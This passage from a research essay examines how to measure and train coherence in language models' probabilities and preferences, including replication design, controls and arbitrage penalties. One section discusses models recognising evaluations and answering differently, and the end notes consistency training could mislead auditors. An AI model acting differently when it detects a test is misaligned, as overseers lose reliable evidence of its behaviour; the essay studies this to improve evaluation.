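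A composite index doesn't remove every confound. It includes mathematics benchmarks, and skill at mathematics also helps a model answer questions about probability, so a correlation between the index and coherence might mostly reflect arithmetic. Benchmark scores also depend on how long a system reasons. If researchers turn reasoning off for a coherence test, they are testing a different system from the one that was benchmarked.

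### Why the trends may flatter frontier models

Measured coherence can rise because a model's answers become less noisy, even if its way of weighing evidence stays the same. Suppose a model's likelihoods and its changes of belief both reflect the same correct updates, but quirks of wording add independent errors to each. If the variance of each error is k times the variance of the correct updates, then

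BCC = 1 / (1 + k).

A fall in k from 0.52 to 0.35 would produce the entire rise in the Llama models' scores. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the slope would then equal the BCC, and in both models it was far lower. But noise may be part of the explanation, and any gain from falling noise ends once the noise is gone.

Noise also explains much of the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models that Ge and colleagues compared. The models had almost identical fitted attitudes to risk (0.84 for the assistant and 0.85 for the maths model, where 1 is risk neutral) and weighted probabilities similarly. They differed mainly in how consistently they chose the option with the higher fitted value. When the gambles involved losses, the maths model nearly always chose it, while the assistant's choices were close to random.

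Familiarity with the test could have a similar effect. Allais's lotteries and Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in many textbooks, often with an explanation of which answers are consistent. A model that has memorized the explanation can pass without having consistent preferences about anything else. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training text, so their scores might rise for this reason alone. But textbooks also report what most people choose, so a model might instead learn to reproduce the typical mistake.

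Memorising a list of outcomes such as the one in *Utility Engineering* helps a model less, because the list has no answer key. But the list has been public since 2025, along with an analysis of how models ranked the outcomes, so newer models may have been trained on both. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by writing gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them, though a model may still recognise the type of problem.

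Some tests also give better scores to models that commit to fewer claims. Mohammad and Hasan found with small Qwen models that a larger model can contradict itself less often only because it rarely says yes. If the next larger model says yes more often, its contradictions may increase again.

### Why frontier models may do better than the trends suggest

A small model can fail a coherence test because it misread the question. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that a bridge will open this year. When asked how likely the bridge is not to open this year, it should say 0.3, but one time in five it overlooks the word "not" and says 0.7. Its average answer is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and its probabilities for the two outcomes sum to 1.08. A bettor could exploit this, so the error matters in practice. But the model has only one belief about the bridge, and a model with the same belief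 that read the question correctly would pass.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) states the general problem in its title. A coherence test usually requires a model to follow instructions, keep track of labels and answer in a set format, which are all harder for small models. Michaelov and colleagues avoided these demands by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which any base model can provide. Researchers can't easily use this method to test choices between lotteries.

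If small models fail many questions because they misread them, coherence will appear to improve quickly as models learn to read the questions correctly, then more slowly once they can. Extrapolating from the early gains would then overestimate later progress, and the small models' low scores would not show that language models in general have incoherent beliefs.

Easy tests can hide real differences between the best models. Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose between a better and a worse version of the same outcome. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 99.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 98.8%, which left both almost no room to improve. But when the models compared each version with unrelated outcomes, Opus 4.6 was far more consistent than GPT-5.4.

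A ceiling can mislead in the other direction too. Buchanan and Foster found that models' choices between financial assets were almost perfectly transitive, but the same models might not be transitive about outcomes that are harder to compare.

Some weaknesses of small reasoning models may not exist in large ones. Ge and colleagues also presented their gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so that models had to infer the probabilities. With these lists, most of the open reasoning models (7 to 32 billion parameters) moved much further from maximising expected money than the frontier reasoning models did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was extremely decisive when the prompt stated the probabilities, but much less so when it had to infer them. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little.

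A few of these departures may be reasonable, because a gamble that pays out 70% of the time can easily pay out 15 times in a list of 20 outcomes, and the option that is better by the true probabilities may then look worse. But GPT-5.1 received the same kind of lists. Someone who had tested only the 7-billion-parameter model might have concluded that training in mathematics helps only when the prompt states the probabilities, which is not true of GPT-5.1.

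## What repeating the tests on frontier systems would show

The trends described so far end well below the capability of current frontier models, so the best way to find out whether they continue is to run the tests on those models. Every test would need to be run on the same models, because the original studies used different ones. If one model ranks outcomes consistently and another gives coherent probabilities, we don't know whether the two kinds of coherence occur together.

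### A common set of tests

A replication should give every model the same five kinds of test:

- Ranking: forced choices between the *Utility Engineering* outcomes, with enough sets of three to count cycles, plus the ladders of gradually improving outcomes.
- Risk: paired lotteries like Allais's, some with prizes in hours saved or lives extended instead of dollars.
- Probability: questions about logically related events in separate sessions, scored by arbitrage profit.
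- Updating: the model's prior, likelihoods and posterior, each from a separate session.
- Action: a probability in one session and, in another, a decision that depends on it.

Using the original items makes the results comparable with earlier ones, and adding new items shows whether familiarity with the originals raised the scores. The new items may be harder, but an older model can help measure the difference in difficulty. A model from 2024 can't have trained on the *Utility Engineering* list, which appeared in 2025. Suppose it scores 80% on the list and 76% on the new items, while a frontier model scores 92% and 80%. Difficulty probably explains about four points of the frontier model's 12-point gap, and familiarity may explain the other eight.

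Researchers should ask every question in both orders, repeat it at a temperature that lets the answers vary, decide in advance how to analyse the results, and report each kind of test separately. Dragonevskiy had planned to stop his project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. But that median combined several kinds of question, some of which a model can pass by being confident about everything. On claims and their negations in Russian, the median for his smallest model was 0.472, close to the maximum of 0.5.

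### Access and cost

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the hardest measure to apply to frontier systems. Calculating it requires the probability a model gives to text the researcher supplies, such as "social observers" after "I prefer reading". Closed services generally don't return these probabilities, even when they return them for the model's own output. A direct replication therefore requires models whose weights researchers can download.

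Some of these are large. Qwen3-235B-A22B has about 16 times as many parameters as the largest model in the BCC study, although it uses only about 22 billion of them for each token. But the most capable systems, which matter most here, are closed, so the replication would leave them out.

The BCC takes little computation. A test with ten categories, each with five classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three histories, requires 150 priors, 3,000 likelihoods and 3,000 posteriors. Getting the hardware to run a large model can be harder. Ajayi and colleagues left out one accuracy figure for the base version of GLM-4.5 because they lacked access to the necessary processors.

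Researchers could ask closed models to state the same probabilities as numbers. This would be a different test, so they should first run both versions on the open models. If both rank those models in the same order, the stated numbers would be a more credible substitute.

Closed services restrict other settings too. Andrews and Sarkar couldn't set the temperature for GPT-5.6 or the Claude models. Mikaelson and colleagues couldn't turn off reasoning in several frontier models, so researchers may only be able to compare lower and higher reasoning effort in those models.

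The number of queries is manageable. The ladder study used 4,200 calls per ladder, or about 420,000 for one model in one reasoning mode. Sixteen such configurations would need 6.7 million. But most of the repeated calls at a temperature of 0 gave the same answer, so one call in each order would have cut the total per configuration to 42,000. Researchers could use the saved calls to test reworded questions. The basic stock-return test needs 1,400 questions per model, and all 68 rewordings of the token gamble need about 37,400.

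Researchers should also count refusals. Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question when a model refused to answer, which gives a complete set of probabilities but could hide a tendency to refuse some wordings more often than others.

### Controls

To interpret a score, researchers need to know what a model without coherent preferences would get. Ajayi and colleagues predicted choices from a ladder's step and the statement it was paired with. They measured accuracy by how often the prediction was higher for a case in which the model chose the ladder's outcome than for one in which it didn't. The average was 91.8%. When they shuffled the step labels, it fell to 66.4%, not 50%, because models choose some comparison statements more often than others. Without this control, a score of 66% would look like modest evidence that models respond to the steps.

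Imran and colleagues suggest another useful control for the BCC, a network with random weights. Its score should be close to zero. A clearly positive score would mean that something in the texts or the calculation was producing a correlation without any learning.

Researchers also need to check that they are recording the intended answer. In one of Dragonevskiy's early runs, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the recorded answers, and he discarded the run. His filter missed the problem because it checked only that most of the probability went to recognised answers. Including questions with obvious answers would have exposed the reversal.

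The format of a question can change the apparent shape of a model's utility function. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) examined how ten models said they would feel about winning or losing money. When the models rated each amount alone, their ratings plotted against the amounts formed a strong curve, but when they could compare amounts, their ratings were nearly proportional to them. The study concludes that models construct these valuations when asked, instead of retrieving them from a fixed scale. Researchers who repeated the test in only one format could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a property of the model.

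### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that a question belongs to a test and answer it differently. It might calculate expected values because examiners usually want that, or choose the cautious option because its developers reward caution. Imran and colleagues point out that better updating makes this problem worse, because a model that infers well from subtle cues is more likely to detect an evaluation.

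More capable models could score higher because they recognise more test questions, even if they are no more coherent in ordinary use. Suppose two models both answer coherently 95% of the time when they recognise a test and 70% of the time otherwise, including in ordinary use. The weaker model recognises one test question in five and scores 75%, while the stronger one recognises four in five and scores 90%.

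Several checks could reveal this:

- Researchers can present the same decision as an explicit gamble and as part of ordinary work, such as choosing a delivery contract after reading a long email thread. They should put the explicit gamble in an equally long text, in case the length alone causes mistakes.
- They can tell the model in some sessions that it is taking a test and in others that its choice will take effect.
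- They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.
- With open weights, they can train a probe to detect recognition in the model's internal activity, weaken that signal, and see whether the answers change.

Mikaelson and colleagues came close to one of these checks. In one variation, they told the model that a financial adviser would review its answer, and such additions hardly affected most of the frontier models. But the published figures leave out the most variable fifth of the wordings, and the researchers told the models that they were playing a choice game. The result shows stability in an obvious test, but the same models might choose differently when doing real work.

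### Which results would favour which explanation

If frontier models turn out to be more coherent, the following comparisons would help explain why.

| Explanation | Results that would favour it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale itself | Larger models are more coherent than smaller ones with the same training, even with reasoning off | Size makes little difference once training is matched |
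| Reasoning at answer time | The same model is more coherent with reasoning on, including on unfamiliar choices | Reasoning helps only with standard calculations |
| Post-training | An assistant is more coherent than its own base model when researchers score both in the same way | The base model does as well or better |
| Measurement artefact | The gains disappear with fresh items, another answer format or a correction for noise, or the controls score almost as well | The gains survive all these changes |

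More than one explanation may be right. Suppose a small model scores 50% without reasoning and 70% with it, while a large one scores 60% and 71%. The large model leads by ten points without reasoning but by only one with it, so reasoning can apparently make up for most of the difference in size. Researchers would miss this if they tested each model in only one mode.

The ladder study lacked a fair comparison between a base model and its assistant. To make one, researchers should score both from token probabilities on the same plain text, then test the assistant again in its usual chat format.

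Mikaelson and colleagues' study of 15 OpenAI models comes closest so far to comparing models across both size and generation. In each of five generations, larger models gave steadier answers to the token gamble. The small models' attitudes to risk were erratic, with certainty equivalents of 10.02 for GPT-4.1 mini and 7.06 for the newer GPT-5.4 nano. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of risk neutrality. Newer training seems to have removed most of the effect of size on this task. The study doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, and the task is easy.

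Post-training can also improve coherence without targeting it. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions. Its forecasts became less exploitable, even though the training did not reward consistency.

### Mixed results

Frontier models would probably do well on some tests and badly on others. It would not be surprising if a model had coherent probabilities but incoherent preferences, because developers can check forecasts against events but have no comparable check on a choice between raising literacy and lengthening lives. Such a model could forecast well and still be vulnerable to a money pump.

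A model could also have coherent preferences and incoherent probabilities. It would pursue a stable aim but choose bad ways to achieve it, and rewording the same facts might change what it chose. Better forecasts would make it more effective at pursuing its aim, whether good or bad.

A model's probabilities and preferences might also each be coherent but not fit together, which only the tests of action could reveal.

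### What the tests could not establish

Even perfect scores would not show that a model's aims are good. To learn that, people would have to examine what it prefers and how it behaves, and judge whether those preferences are acceptable.

Perfect scores also would not show that the model has beliefs in a fuller sense. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to actual beliefs. A spreadsheet that counts how many of a stock's past returns fell in each range would pass their test, but few people would say it has beliefs about the stock.

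Short questions are also weak evidence about long autonomous work. If an agent has a 99% chance of making each decision consistently with its earlier ones, and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of making 200 decisions without a conflict. It might do better if it reviews its plans and corrects mistakes, or worse if it lets them affect later decisions. Researchers could insert test questions into a long project to see whether the answers drift, but the results would cover only projects of the kind and length they tried. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict how models behave as agents.

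### Penalties that need no right answers

A replication would measure coherence, but Andrews also proposes using such measurements in training. A researcher generates choice problems, collects a model's answers and calculates a penalty based on how far they are from fitting any coherent set of beliefs or preferences. The researcher doesn't need to know what happened or which choice was best. The penalty is based on theorems that give the exact conditions under which such a set exists, so if it is zero, no other test of the same answers could find a violation, though the model's answers to new questions might still contain one.

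For probabilities, the penalty is arbitrage profit, based on de Finetti's theorem. For budget choices, it is 1 minus Afriat's score, so a shopper who scores 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.2. This penalty can be zero despite a violation if one basket costs exactly what the shopper spent on another. Andrews proves that choosing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem. GPT-3.5 already averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's score in the 2023 study of budget choices, so a useful test of newer models would need more goods and more varied budgets.

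The remaining penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using a theorem that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Suppose a rain ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. A model makes two purchases in separate sessions:

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Budget | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
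| Session 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $20 | 24 | 14 |
| Session 2 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $10 | 7 | 12 |

The purchases satisfy GARP, the axiom that Afriat's score is based on. The tickets from session 1 would have cost $18 in session 2, when the model had only $10, so a single ranking of baskets can explain both choices.

They don't fit expected utility with a single credence in rain, at least if the model's utility function is concave. In session 1, the last cent spent on each kind of ticket should add the same expected utility:

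Cr(rain) × u′(24) / 0.60 = Cr(dry) × u′(14) / 0.40,

where u′(x) is the utility of a little more money when the ticket pays x dollars in total. Concavity means that u′(24) is no larger than u′(14), so Cr(rain) / Cr(dry) must be at least 0.60 / 0.40. The model's credence in rain must therefore be at least 60%. The same reasoning for session 2 shows that it must be at most 40%.

To measure the size of the violation, Andrews ignores larger and larger differences between holdings until the contradiction disappears. Here, it disappears when we ignore every comparison in which the smaller holding is at least 7/12 of the larger. His index E is therefore 7/12, and the penalty, 1 − E, is about 0.42.

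Andrews found no earlier study that had applied this kind of test to a language model, and he reports no experiments. Adding the test to the replication would be valuable because it could identify a model whose forecasts and rankings are coherent separately but not together. However, the test works only for choices about money, and failing it may reflect a reasonable departure from the axioms. For example, some people prefer a known 50% chance to an unknown one, and Andrews notes that this preference may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty. Training on the penalty would train away that preference.

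### Coherence as a training target

Dragonevskiy has trained small models with a de Finetti-style penalty. In his first experiment, he trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the same factual questions correctly, and also penalised one of them for any arbitrage profit on negations and on differences between Russian and English. He ran the experiment four times.

The median arbitrage profit on negations was 0.237 before training. It rose to 0.331 in the copy trained only on facts and fell to 0.003 in the copy with the penalty. But half of the penalised runs failed badly. Some models became coherent by answering 50% to everything, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little relation to the truth.

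Dragonevskiy then added a term that penalised the squared error of the model's probabilities on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median arbitrage profit on negations averaged 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The method was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Profit on negations fell to zero, but in one of four runs accuracy on facts dropped to 51.3%, about the level of guessing.

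The error term needs correct answers, so the successful version loses part of the appeal of Andrews's proposal. The error term alone reduced the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, but it did not reduce disagreements between languages, which required the arbitrage penalty. These results come from a single-author preprint on small models, so they show that the method can work but not that it would work on a frontier system.

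If a model has not been trained to lower its arbitrage profit, a low profit is some evidence that it forecasts well, because more coherent models have also tended to be more accurate. Training a model to lower the profit can break this connection, as the failed runs showed. A low profit after that training is direct evidence only that the model is coherent on questions like those it was trained on. The same is true if a developer uses software to adjust a model's probabilities after it answers. When Dragonevskiy made such adjustments, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of claims and negations but fell by 3.3 points on pairs that asked the same thing in different formats.

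Researchers can learn more by keeping some kinds of questions out of training. Dragonevskiy's penalty did not cover transitivity, such as inferring that one mountain is higher than another from their heights relative to a third. With the error term included, the average arbitrage profit on these questions still fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. In the first experiment, conjunctions such as "A and B" showed no improvement over the untrained model. Some untested patterns will always remain, because checking the coherence of a large set of logically related claims is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

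Training a model to act as it says it will raises similar problems. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models when their descriptions of their behaviour matched what they did. In one experiment, models learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and then had to report each coin's bias. Consistency training on 40 of the coins made the reports more accurate for ten others, raising R² from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

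Another experiment tested two ways of training the model so that its descriptions of how it would handle harmful requests matched what it did. One changed the descriptions, and an outside model's success at predicting refusals from them rose from 36% to 92%. The other changed the behaviour, which reduced failures on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. Both make the model more consistent, so an auditor who saw only a consistency score couldn't tell whether the model had started refusing harmful requests or had stopped claiming that it would.
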